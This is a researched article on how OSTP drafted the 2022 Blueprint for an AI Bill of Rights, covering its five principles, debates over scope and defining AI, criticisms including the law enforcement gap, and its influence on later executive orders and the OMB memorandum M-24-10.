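# Suresh Venkatasubramanian on drafting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

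## How the Blueprint was drafted, 2021 to 2022

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 73-page white paper on protecting people from harm by automated systems, which include artificial intelligence (AI) and much simpler software that makes or assists decisions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it on 4 October 2022, under President Joe Biden. It is not legally binding.

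Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, is a computer scientist at Brown University. He studies algorithmic fairness, which concerns how automated decisions come to treat some groups worse than others and how to correct that. He joined OSTP in May 2021 and served as Assistant Director for Science and Justice, according to a biography from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* gives 15 August 2022 as the date he left. He gave his fullest account of the drafting in a podcast a week after the Blueprint was published, Justin Hendrix's *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

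Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. By its own description, the office also coordinates policy between agencies and helps review federal research spending. It cannot write regulations. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that staff needed lawyers present whenever they spoke to regulators and could not "just go and talk to the FTC", the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The team had no power to instruct the agencies it was writing for, which partly explains why so much of the drafting consisted of talking to them.

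### Five principles and a technical companion

OSTP built the Blueprint around five principles. They apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services.

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before they release it, monitor it afterwards, and accept that the right outcome may be not to use it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: a system should not contribute to unjustified worse treatment of people, or worse results for them, on the basis of race, sex, age, disability or another trait that the law protects.
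- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data that the context strictly requires, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a problem right quickly.

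In the interview with Hendrix, Venkatasubramanian summarized the Blueprint's principles more briefly. He said technology should work, should not discriminate or gather data "willy-nilly", and should be visible and accountable, with people to fall back on because technologies fail. He found it a little surprising that anyone had to say this.

The principles take up three pages. Most of the rest is the technical companion, which Venkatasubramanian said is why the document has 73 pages rather than five. OSTP's *From Principles to Practice* explains that the companion has three parts for each principle, covering why the principle matters, what to expect of automated systems, and real examples of laws and practices consistent with the principle.

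OSTP's *Notice and Explanation* argues for the principle of notice and explanation with examples of people who could not contest a decision because they did not know what had produced it. One was an older person with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The person's lawyer could not work out why until a witness in court revealed that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to decide who qualified.

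The expectations that follow are much more specific. The organisation that uses the system should publish a plain-language description of how it works, and should name who designed each component and who is using it. People should hear about the system before or while it affects them, and should get an explanation with the decision or soon after. That explanation has to reflect the factors that led to the decision. It should also suit its reader, since someone preparing an appeal needs different information from an expert checking the system. The most demanding expectation covers high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, where OSTP wanted only fully transparent models, whose whole behaviour someone can explain in advance, rather than models interpreted after the decision. Developers who followed this would have to rule out many machine-learning methods from the start.

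The examples at the end of the chapter are mostly laws. Lenders must, in certain circumstances, give reasons to people they refuse credit. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal financial regulator, added that this duty still applies when a lender uses an algorithm too complex for it to understand. California requires warehouse employers to describe in writing the quotas they set for workers. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the team collected such cases to show that its proposals were not "pie in the sky". The cases do show this for notice, but they offer less support for the expectation about transparent models, where the nearest entries are federal research programmes on explainable AI.

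### The op-ed and the public consultation

The public part of the work began on 8 October 2021, when OSTP's director, Eric Lander, and his deputy for science and society, Alondra Nelson, published an opinion piece in WIRED, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. Lander and Nelson (2021) announced that the office was developing principles with input from the public. They argued that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed one to guard against the powerful technologies they had created. They suggested some possibilities for discussion but left the contents open. They also asked for evidence from people including workers whose employers gave them fitness trackers to monitor fatigue and teachers whose software was supposed to spot inattentive students. According to The Regulatory Review's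 *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* (2022), Lander and Nelson saw listing rights as only a first step, since agencies would still have to decide how to enforce them.

Venkatasubramanian, five months into the job by then, described the Blueprint to Hendrix as the result of the plan in that op-ed. He said the aim was to go beyond very high-level principles and connect them to specific guidance. Some work had started earlier. Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022) reports his estimate of 14 months of research and collaboration, which would put the start at about August 2021.

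On the day of the op-ed, OSTP issued a request for information on biometric technologies, such as face recognition, which drew 130 responses. The following month it ran six online panels, each with an outside co-host. OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights for an Automated Society* (2021) lists the panels, scheduled between 15 and 23 November, on consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. Two listening sessions on biometrics, on 18 and 29 November, drew more than 300 people in total.

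The panels included both companies and their critics. The social welfare panel had the chief executive of ID.me, which sells identity checks to government agencies, and a legal-aid lawyer from Philadelphia. The panel on equal opportunity included the head of pymetrics, a maker of hiring tests, and a tenants' advocate from New York. According to OSTP's *Listening to the American People*, speakers on both panels called for notice, explanations, and a way to opt out in favour of a human process. Those requests are very close to the last two of the five principles. OSTP wrote the panel summaries as an appendix to the Blueprint, so hindsight may partly explain the similarity, though it also published recordings of all six panels.

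The influence of the private meetings is harder to judge. Venkatasubramanian recalled many one-on-one conversations with companies and other groups, and singled out some high-school students who campaign on these issues. OSTP's appendix lists dozens of participants, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. But only some of the meetings dealt with the Blueprint, while others supplied general background, and the list does not record what anyone said or show who changed the text.

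### Drafting alongside the agencies

People waiting for the document grew impatient, and Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix he chose to interpret this as excitement. He gave two main reasons for the delay. The first was that everyone in the US government had to be comfortable with what the White House was going to say. The second was that specific advice takes longer to write than general advice, because the team had to understand what was happening inside each agency or sector before it could recommend anything that people there could act on. In his interview with Brown University, he said, for example, that what makes sense for health diagnostic tools doesn't really work for tools that courts use. The team was also asking agencies what they were doing with automated systems themselves, and some answers came slowly.

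Endnotes in OSTP's chapter on notice and explanation show that the drafters consulted web pages on 2 May, 4 June and 20 July 2022. At least part of the companion was therefore still in progress less than four weeks before Venkatasubramanian left.

Agencies were talking to OSTP throughout the drafting, Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix, and the team often tested an idea from the draft against something an agency was planning, to see whether the idea made sense there. He called this "dogfooding", a word Google staff use for trying out your own product before giving it to anyone else. He presented it as an initial check that this kind of guidance could help an agency, and did not claim that the guidance would work in every sector. He gave no example of an idea that failed, so it is hard to know how severe the test was.

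Venkatasubramanian used hiring as an example of the detail that the team had to learn. If a company buys software to screen job applicants and it rejects qualified people because of a disability, the EEOC is the obvious agency to act. But Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher on the same podcast, said that the EEOC could pursue only the employer, not the software's maker. He gave the example of HireVue, a large vendor of hiring tools. Venkatasubramanian agreed and suggested another route through the Department of Labor, whose Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs could influence hiring by issuing guidelines for any company with federal contracts. Jenny Yang, who ran that office, had moderated OSTP's panel on equal opportunity. This is how the two men described the agencies' powers in October 2022.

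Neither route reached the vendor directly. In his *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian* to the EEOC in January 2023, he complained of a lack of accountability as responsibility shifts between the vendors of hiring software and the companies that buy it. So even in hiring, a principle as simple as "systems should not discriminate" had no single enforcer. He told Hendrix that agencies had levers but had to use them "in a very careful way" because of the constraints on each. He counted hiring among the areas the government understood best. In law enforcement, he saw well-known concerns and very little governance. Investigators there can use software whose results never come before a court.

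### The complaint that the draft was too negative

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that some people in government questioned the team's tone early on, asking "why are you being so negative?" and why the team was "dissing on tech". He did not say who they were. He said he was writing against the Trump administration's work on AI. As charitably as he could, he paraphrased that work as a belief that AI is awesome and the country needs more of it, with an afterthought about avoiding a couple of bad things.

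He replied that he is a computer scientist and does not want to insult his own people. He said that nobody claims seat belts make cars worse, and that the belts let people drive more, and faster, safely.

Venkatasubramanian has kept using the seatbelt comparison. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Venkatasubramanian (2023) told senators about a visit to the place where he grew up, when his four-year-old son persuaded a driver to put on his seatbelt. The advocacy group EqualAI called its podcast episode with him *Can AI be as safe as our seatbelts?*, and its summary mentions another of his themes, that a failure of imagination is behind AI's current problems. His reply to people who see a trade-off between guardrails and innovation had also become sharper by the time of his EEOC testimony. He argued there that guardrails feed innovation and that these people are in effect advocating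 "sloppy, badly engineered and irresponsible technologies".

The seat belt comparison works as an answer about tone, since a person can want seat belts and still like cars, but his evidence for it as a claim about innovation is suggestive at best. He told the senators that researchers first built methods for explaining an AI system's predictions so that people could catch errors and appeal, and that scientists then used the same methods to find patterns in data, with results in fields from cosmology to chemistry. That is a real benefit, but the researchers were responding to a problem, and he did not point to a rule that had made them do it. Speaking to Brown University, he made comparisons with prescription drugs, cars and aircraft. Regulators can keep an untested drug off the market, but OSTP had no such power over software and could only describe safeguards.

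### Publication, and Sorelle Friedler's account

Venkatasubramanian was back at Brown by the time the Blueprint came out, and returned to Washington for the White House ceremony on 4 October 2022. Other members of the team, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), signed the launch-day post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They recommended the Blueprint to a wide range of users, including project managers, who could use it as a checklist while designing a product, and parents, who could take questions from it to a school. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduced Venkatasubramanian to its podcast audience as a co-author, and he spoke to Hendrix of "a whole team of us". When Engler thanked him and everyone at OSTP at the end of their interview, he replied that a lot of people had worked hard on it and that they were still there doing the work, although he had left.

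One of them was Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College and a former Google software engineer, who was OSTP's Assistant Director for Data and Democracy. She gave her account at a public event on 5 December 2022, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Her account matches his on most points, including the decision to define the Blueprint's reach by a system's impact on people. They differ slightly on the origin of the technical companion. He traced the idea to the plan in the 2021 op-ed. She said that businesses, engineers and policymakers had told OSTP during the work that they needed resources to help them create protections, and that the team took this seriously. Both accounts can be true, but in hers the public had a larger part in shaping the document.

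They also made different claims for its novelty. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the Blueprint set out, for the first time, what AI and automation mean for civil rights and civil liberties. Friedler said that she was "in no way claiming that we are breaking new ground" with the principles. Plenty of companies had already published ethical principles for AI. She hoped to add the weight of the White House and to start moving from principles to practice. The two claims are compatible because he was talking about the US government and she was talking about the whole field.

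Friedler drew her own analogy from software engineering. She told the Brookings Institution audience that testing a system and monitoring it after release are standard practice in the industry, and that the team wanted companies to add less common steps, such as checking for worse results among particular demographic groups. She admitted that some of these steps are "tricky to do well", a difficulty that is easy to miss in the seat-belt comparison.

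She also explained why the Blueprint covers harm to communities as well as to individuals. An AI system can draw conclusions about people who are not in its data, based on what their friends share online or where they live. These people may not know that the system affects them. She argued that some harms are therefore easier to find by looking at a whole community.

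## The arguments over scope, title and legal force

### The two-part scope test

Friedler and Venkatasubramanian both described a scope based on impact. The Blueprint covers a system only if it is automated and could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services.

OSTP made the automation test very easy to meet by defining an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excluded only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. Most of the limits on scope come from the impact test, which covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, equal opportunities in areas such as housing and work, and access to essentials such as health care and government benefits. Neither test depends on which technique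 the software uses.

A landlord might screen tenants with a simple regression, a formula that weighs each applicant's income, debts and past evictions to predict who will miss the rent. This system counts as automated because it aids a decision, even if the landlord makes the final choice. It can also keep someone from getting a home, so the Blueprint covers it. The White House's *Examples of Automated Systems* lists tenant-screening algorithms.

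A spreadsheet rule that stops a family's benefits when its recorded income passes a threshold is also covered. The spreadsheet might count as data storage if it only held the family's records, but its formula determines who gets paid. The White House list includes software that makes benefits decisions fully or partly by itself, and even software that only matches records for the official who decides.

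An advanced image generator is a harder case, although it is by far the most sophisticated of the three. It interacts with people, so it is automated. Drawing a dragon for a friend affects nobody's rights, but the same generator may be able to produce a fake nude picture of a real person, and the test depends on what a system has the potential to do. OSTP gave "nudification" apps as an example of harm and expected developers to guard against foreseeable misuse. The scope test has no threshold for how common or likely the harmful use must be, so a company would struggle to argue that its generator was out of scope because most customers used it for fun.

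The breadth of the definition alarmed the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In a launch-day statement that WRAL TechWire printed in full, the Chamber warned that "basic computing" could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems. It did not mention the question about impact, which excludes most basic computing. OSTP also wanted safeguards to be proportionate to the possible harm, so a system that met both parts of the test would not automatically need the heaviest ones. The Chamber's point about uncertainty was stronger. OSTP defined rights, opportunities and access at length but did not define "meaningfully", the word on which the hard cases depend.

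### Why Venkatasubramanian would not define AI

The official reason, given in the White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, is that definitions of AI change with the speed of innovation and that less sophisticated tools can also do harm. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix more bluntly that what people called AI in October 2022 could change by November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. He remembered a time when researchers avoided the label and said they were doing computer vision or machine learning instead. Whether someone calls logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how likely a yes-or-no outcome is, AI could depend, he said, on whether they want to sell it or would rather not talk about it.

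This had been a practical problem inside the government. An order from the end of the first Trump administration required agencies to list their uses of AI, and Venkatasubramanian said that large agencies often had trouble knowing whether they used any. Hendrix asked whether people could dodge such questions by calling a system something else, and Venkatasubramanian answered, "Yes. Absolutely." Engler added that the models behind mortgages, car loans and property appraisals may not feel like AI to some people but have enormous consequences.

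Venkatasubramanian's other reason was political. People fight over definitions, he said, "because the stakeholders have a stake in defining them the way they do". A list of bad technologies would also invite the reply that some technology is good. He thought the government could ask who was getting hurt without joining either argument.

He had already been through an argument over scope, on OSTP's request for information about biometrics. *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) named him as the contact for questions. It defined biometric information as any measurements of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, or data derived from them. This covered systems that recognise people by their faces or fingerprints, and systems that infer a mental or emotional state, for example from the way someone types.

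MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, objected that this matched neither existing federal policy nor international standards. It wanted to reserve the word "biometrics" for questions of identity. It explained that inconsistent terms had led people to confuse different technologies and their risks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a White House subcommittee wrote a glossary, which agencies had mostly followed for fifteen years. Biometric Update's *Industry, civil society weigh in on biometrics policy* reports that a software industry group complained about the phrase "derived data". The Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?* reports that most respondents agreed on the core idea of checking identity but disagreed over how far the law should extend to tools such as skin cancer detectors.

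Venkatasubramanian paraphrased the complaints to Hendrix as "You have not used our definition. This is not legitimate." His explanation, that people defend the definitions that suit them, fits an industry group better than it fits MITRE, which does not make or sell biometric technology. MITRE argued largely on technical grounds that a finding about one kind of biometric in one setting is usually wrong for another, and that software that guesses at emotions needs a different analysis. That is a good reason to evaluate these systems separately. But OSTP was asking about the people these systems affect, and a person who loses a job because software misjudged her mood has much the same complaint as one who loses it because software mistook her for somebody else.

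### Europe's definition, and the case for having one

Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the European Union (EU) "made a big mistake trying to define AI" and would create problems for itself that it could not resolve. EU lawmakers had by then spent more than a year on the AI Act, a single law for many uses of AI, without settling the definition.

The EU did agree on a definition. Article 3 of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy, may adapt after its release, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The European Commission's original proposal included a list of techniques, which the final text drops. The strong form of his prediction was therefore wrong, since the difficulty of defining AI did not stop the EU from passing a law.

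A weaker form of the argument holds up better. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively, and the Commission warned that no list could sort systems automatically. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, some simple prediction methods, and some uses of linear and logistic regression. The passage on regression, which concerns mathematical optimisation, leaves it unclear whether a regression that scores people is excluded. On this reading the image generator is clearly AI, the spreadsheet rule is not, and the landlord's formula might be. The Blueprint clearly covers the formula and the spreadsheet rule, but it is less clear whether it covers the image generator.

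This comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the definition only determines which systems the AI Act covers. The Act's heaviest duties depend on what a system is for, and Engler told the Brookings Institution audience that the EU's list of high-impact uses looked similar to the Blueprint's. A separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whatever technique produces them. A European family that lost its benefits because of a spreadsheet could therefore have some protection.

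There is also a good case for definitions. Companies need to be able to work out in advance whether a law with penalties applies to them, and a court cannot decide a case on Venkatasubramanian's slogan, "The impact is the point". OSTP could accept a vague scope because the Blueprint was not binding. It still had to define "automated system", and the argument shifted to that definition. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the words "include, but are not limited to" made the term needlessly uncertain, and that the definitions could make it harder for the US and its allies to agree on a vocabulary.

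Two Republican House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, took up the issue in January 2023, just after the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a framework for managing AI risks that Congress had requested. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*, the chairmen wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework "on fundamental issues like defining AI". A committee spokesperson told FedScoop that the differing definitions were their main concern. Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*, had said at the framework's launch that NIST was "at the table" while OSTP developed the Blueprint. FedScoop reported that OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, also stressed the close partnership in her reply to the chairmen. The partnership makes it less likely that the mismatch was careless, but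 a company that wanted to follow both documents still had to reconcile two sets of definitions.

Lawmakers have continued to struggle with how to define AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours light regulation, advised a House working group on privacy, formed in 2025, against putting "expansive or overly broad definitions of AI" into privacy law. It recommended a "tech-neutral approach", which is close to Venkatasubramanian's own view, but it also wanted Congress to override state rules on automated decisions. California's privacy regulator avoided the word AI in rules that took effect in January 2026, and used the term "automated decisionmaking technology" instead. It then had to decide how much of a decision the technology must make for the rules to apply. An early draft included tools that substantially helped a person to decide, while the final rules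 cover only those that replace human decision-making or come close to it. Researchers at Brown and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have since studied how US bills define AI.

### The criticisms at publication

Many of the first reviews complained that the Blueprint was not binding. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* pointed to the lack of meaningful enforcement. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that people who said this were "absolutely correct", but that theirs was "a limiting view of what this can be". He said the document might never have appeared if the team had tried for something like the AI Act. He preferred to publish a starting point for regulators and state legislatures to use.

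Engler was less patient with this criticism. In Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, he wrote that "OSTP's work was never going to have teeth" and that enforcement would come from the agencies. He listed their work on commercial surveillance, hiring, credit, health care, educational technology and property valuation. He also defended the sectoral approach, which leaves the rules to the agencies that already oversee each field. Agencies can treat an algorithm as one part of a larger problem, as the housing department did when it tackled both biased valuation software and biased human appraisers. The disadvantage, he told the Brookings audience, is that "you get nothing" if an agency does not want to act.

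The Blueprint's own disclaimer goes further than either man's summary. OSTP wrote that the document "does not constitute U.S. government policy", does not direct the interpretation of existing law, and does not determine the US position in international negotiations. Two pages later, it called the same document a "national values statement". Haven (2022), in *How to Read the White House's Blueprint*, welcomed the publication and took the long disclaimer as a sign of line-by-line negotiation with agencies and others who wanted fewer limits. That is plausible, but the wording also gave the U.S. Chamber of Commerce an argument against making the Blueprint mandatory, which it used in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023).

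A member of the Brookings Institution audience recalled a more hopeful precedent, a 1973 federal advisory report on computer records. That report had no legal force either, but Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year.

Khari Johnson objected in WIRED that the Blueprint had no power over large technology companies. Venkatasubramanian disagreed that it was aimed only at the federal government, but he did not claim that it could compel a company to do anything. Engler told Hendrix that the government had no regulatory authority over search engines, online platforms and "giant recommender systems", so the White House could only press Congress to act. He slightly overstated this, because civil rights law could apply to a platform on housing even if nobody regulated the platform as a whole. Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, reminded the Brookings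 Institution audience that the government had reached a settlement with Meta that year over how it targeted housing advertisements.

The technology site Protocol said in a headline that the Blueprint lacked specific recommendations for AI rules. Venkatasubramanian responded by pointing to the technical companion, which gives examples of levers that already existed. That is a fair answer for a developer or a state legislator, but less so for the federal government. In an article for Brookings, Engler complained that the Blueprint listed no next steps for OSTP or the White House. He was also disappointed by the agencies' lists of their AI systems. The instructions required only the department, the system's name and a description, and almost every department gave nothing more. On the podcast, Venkatasubramanian agreed that the agencies had failed, but he also blamed the questions. "If you ask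 some basic questions, you'll get basic answers," he told Hendrix.

Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told dot.LA that "bill of rights" was a "grandiose" name for something that was not a law. Engler thought the name was "probably a communications error" and that it might explain why some reporters had expected more. Venkatasubramanian did not defend it, and joked to Hendrix that "we may have had one or two discussions about the title". The title also includes "AI", the one term the drafters refused to define. OSTP's name for the project in November 2021, a "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society", fit the scope test better.

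Some opponents objected to the Blueprint as a whole. Daniel Castro, who directed the think tank Center for Data Innovation, called it "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights" in *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong* (2022). He argued that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply to algorithms, and that vilifying AI would make it harder to compete with China. He quoted the Blueprint as placing AI "among the great challenges posed to democracy", but the full sentence is about using technology "in ways that threaten the rights of the American public", and the next paragraph of the foreword praises the benefits of automated systems. His point about existing law is more serious, and OSTP partly agreed with it, but existing law has gaps, such as the EEOC's inability to pursue the makers of hiring software.

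The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that OSTP had not been open enough, since its only formal request for information had covered biometrics rather than AI in general. OSTP did, however, list the Chamber among the groups it had met. The Chamber also saw no point in giving journalists and other outside evaluators unfiltered access to AI systems while there were no agreed standards for auditing them. The software trade group BSA, by contrast, applauded the Blueprint in *What They Are Saying* (2022), a White House collection of praise.

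### The law enforcement gap

The treatment of the police troubled civil rights advocates most. OSTP wrote in the disclaimer that the principles do not limit any lawful government activity, "including law enforcement, national security, or intelligence activities". It added that telling people about a system may be inappropriate when police need to protect their sources and methods. Engler joked in his Brookings article that the non-binding principles were especially non-binding on law enforcement, and noted that nobody from law enforcement had spoken at the launch.

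The statement that the Blueprint did not limit the police was not quite an exemption, though critics often called it one. The White House list of covered systems includes predictive policing, real-time facial recognition and ankle monitors, and OSTP noted that agencies remain subject to existing oversight. Since the Blueprint could not limit anybody, the statement also changed nothing in law, but it could still affect how police behaved. Jerome Greco, a lawyer who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, told the Brookings Institution audience that it "emboldens" agencies that are used to exemptions.

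Greco described how this works in a criminal case. Police run a photograph through facial recognition software, which picks out his client. They then show a witness the client's picture alongside pictures of similar-looking people, and the witness chooses the client's. Greco can challenge the witness's identification, but not the software that started the process, because prosecutors never present its result as evidence. A right to notice and explanation would help his client more than it would help most people.

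According to The Record, ReNika Moore of the ACLU said that the government must enforce the rights in policing and national security, where the harms are "more common and severe for marginalized groups". The Brookings commentary *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called the carve-out perhaps the document's greatest limitation and recommended an addendum on law enforcement.

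Venkatasubramanian did not defend the gap to Hendrix. He called the use of AI in law enforcement "still work in progress", and said the concerns went beyond facial recognition to software that separates one person's DNA from a mixed sample. Yu told the Brookings Institution audience that he was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer, but believed the political landscape required one for the document to come out at all. Greco suspected that police would have been hard to persuade even without it. Neither worked at OSTP, so these are informed guesses about why the disclaimer is there.

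## From white paper to federal rules, 2022 to 2024

A week after publication, Hendrix asked Venkatasubramanian what would come of the Blueprint, since so much of it seemed to need action by Congress. He replied that there was "no point waiting for one big thing to happen". He wanted advocacy groups to campaign for the principles, state legislators to write them into bills and agencies to put them into guidance, and he expected change to come "bit by bit". He would also welcome Congress passing something like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to make companies assess their automated decisions.

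Venkatasubramanian made his own case to an agency on 31 January 2023, at an EEOC hearing on AI in hiring. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Hearing on Employment Discrimination in AI* puts the audience at nearly 3,000. He asked the Commission to direct the makers of hiring systems to test them together with the people who use them, since a recruiter's response to a score can change the result. He also wanted makers to look for unjustified differences between protected groups, reduce them, and open the results to review. They should keep checking afterwards, because retraining on new data can make a system drift. They should use only data that research had shown to influence the outcome, even if employers had long relied on other data.

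Most of these requests follow the Blueprint closely, so the testimony shows what he meant by taking up the principles piece by piece. But the EEOC could pursue only employers, not software makers, a problem he and Engler had discussed in October. His request for guidance and recommended questions was more realistic, because the EEOC had already issued both on disability law, and an employer could put the questions to its vendor.

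### The definition in Executive Order 14091

On 16 February 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14091*, on racial equity. The order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, repeated the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights described automated systems that "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of a protected trait. Biden's order keeps this wording, with two additions and some trivial changes. It covers "actual or perceived" traits, so it would apply to software that wrongly guesses someone's ethnicity from a surname and then marks the person down for it. It also adds limited English proficiency to the list of traits, which could matter for a benefits chatbot that works well only in English.

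Fast Company correctly wrote that year that the Blueprint's definition had appeared "almost verbatim" in the order, in a profile of Venkatasubramanian quoted by the computing research site CCC Blog. The privacy group EPIC went a little further in *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity*, saying that the White House had explicitly adopted the definition, although the order never names the Blueprint.

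The definition also had less force than its place in an executive order suggests. Agencies had to advance equity whenever they built, bought or used AI and automated systems. But outside the definition, the term "algorithmic discrimination" appears only in a list of opportunities that agencies had to "consider". The order applied in full to 23 departments and agencies, and Biden only encouraged the others, including the EEOC, to comply.

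### Executive Order 14110 and the OMB memorandum

Biden did name the Blueprint in his main order on AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. He cited it first as one of the steps his administration would build on. The other mention had practical consequences. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies run themselves, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework:

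- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after release
- offering human consideration and a remedy when a decision goes against someone.

The order also defined AI, which Venkatasubramanian had refused to do. Its definition, taken from an existing statute, describes machine-based systems that build models through automated analysis and use them to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet rule that stops a family's benefits above a set income would probably fall outside it, because a person wrote the rule.

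On 28 March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its instructions in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. Agencies have to follow OMB memoranda, so this one made parts of the Blueprint compulsory for most of the federal government. That lasted until Trump revoked both orders in January 2025 and OMB replaced the memorandum that April.

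OMB took its definition of AI from a 2019 defence law, but added that no system was too simple to count. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that this brings in linear and logistic regression, such as the logistic regression models that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to sort its patients by risk. Venkatasubramanian had complained that people call logistic regression AI only when it suits them, which federal agencies could no longer do under OMB's definition.

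After that, the scope depended on impact, which OMB defined in terms very close to the Blueprint's. AI was "rights-impacting" if it had a significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities or access to resources and services. But agencies also had to ask whether the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB's definition might therefore exclude a score that a caseworker treats as one factor among many, which the Blueprint would cover.

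Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. By 1 December 2024 it had to apply the minimum practices to every system that affected rights or safety, or stop using the system. Suppose an agency wanted a model to decide which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. It would first have to write down what the model was for, why AI suited the task better than the alternatives, who might suffer if it failed, and where the data came from. It would then test the model in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use it. If the agency went ahead, it would have to train the staff, tell the people affected, monitor the model and review it at least once a year. It would also have to assess the model's effect on equity.

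OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for meeting the minimum practices. A chief AI officer could waive a practice that would reduce overall safety or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The minimum practices did not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the whole memorandum excluded AI used in national security systems.

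OMB went further on policing than OSTP had, listing law enforcement risk assessments among the uses it presumed to affect rights or safety. The memorandum bound only federal agencies, so it did not cover local police like those Greco faces in court. Cody Venzke of the ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step", and said that harmful uses by state governments and national security agencies remained largely unchecked.

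### Asking better questions

M-24-10 also gave OMB another chance to improve the inventories of government AI that had disappointed Engler. He told Hendrix that the first round had left out who built each system, what outcome it predicted, what its risks were and whom to contact about a mistake. Venkatasubramanian partly blamed the questions. He said it was "fiendishly difficult" to get the right answers without knowing what to ask, that vague questions are easy to evade, and that knowing which questions to ask is a skill. An official can answer "Do you use AI?" without giving details, but it is harder to be vague when asked how often a model wrongly rejected people or which groups it was tested on.

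Venkatasubramanian took as his model a 2021 report on AI from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. He praised its very specific questions about how an agency governs, tests and validates a system. OMB's new instructions were closer to that level of detail. From 2024, agencies had to identify which of their systems affected rights or safety, report the risks, including unequal outcomes, and say how they were addressing those risks.

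Wording cannot be the whole explanation, however. The first Trump administration had separately asked agencies which uses of AI they had the authority to regulate. All of them received the same request, but according to Engler, only the Department of Health and Human Services took it seriously, and it identified 12 relevant statutes. Engler suspected that the others felt little motivation to answer, partly because the order came from Trump and the government then changed hands. Venkatasubramanian also wanted more pressure on the agencies to deliver.

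### How much influence the Blueprint had

The main evidence against the Blueprint's influence comes from *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024), a study by three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University. They searched the public records of the 15 federal departments, starting a year after the Blueprint was published. Only five had mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. They counted twelve that had done work in line with at least one of its principles since October 2022, although they list only two exceptions, Interior and Transportation, which would make it thirteen. They judged the Blueprint's impact on the departments to be "limited to non-existent".

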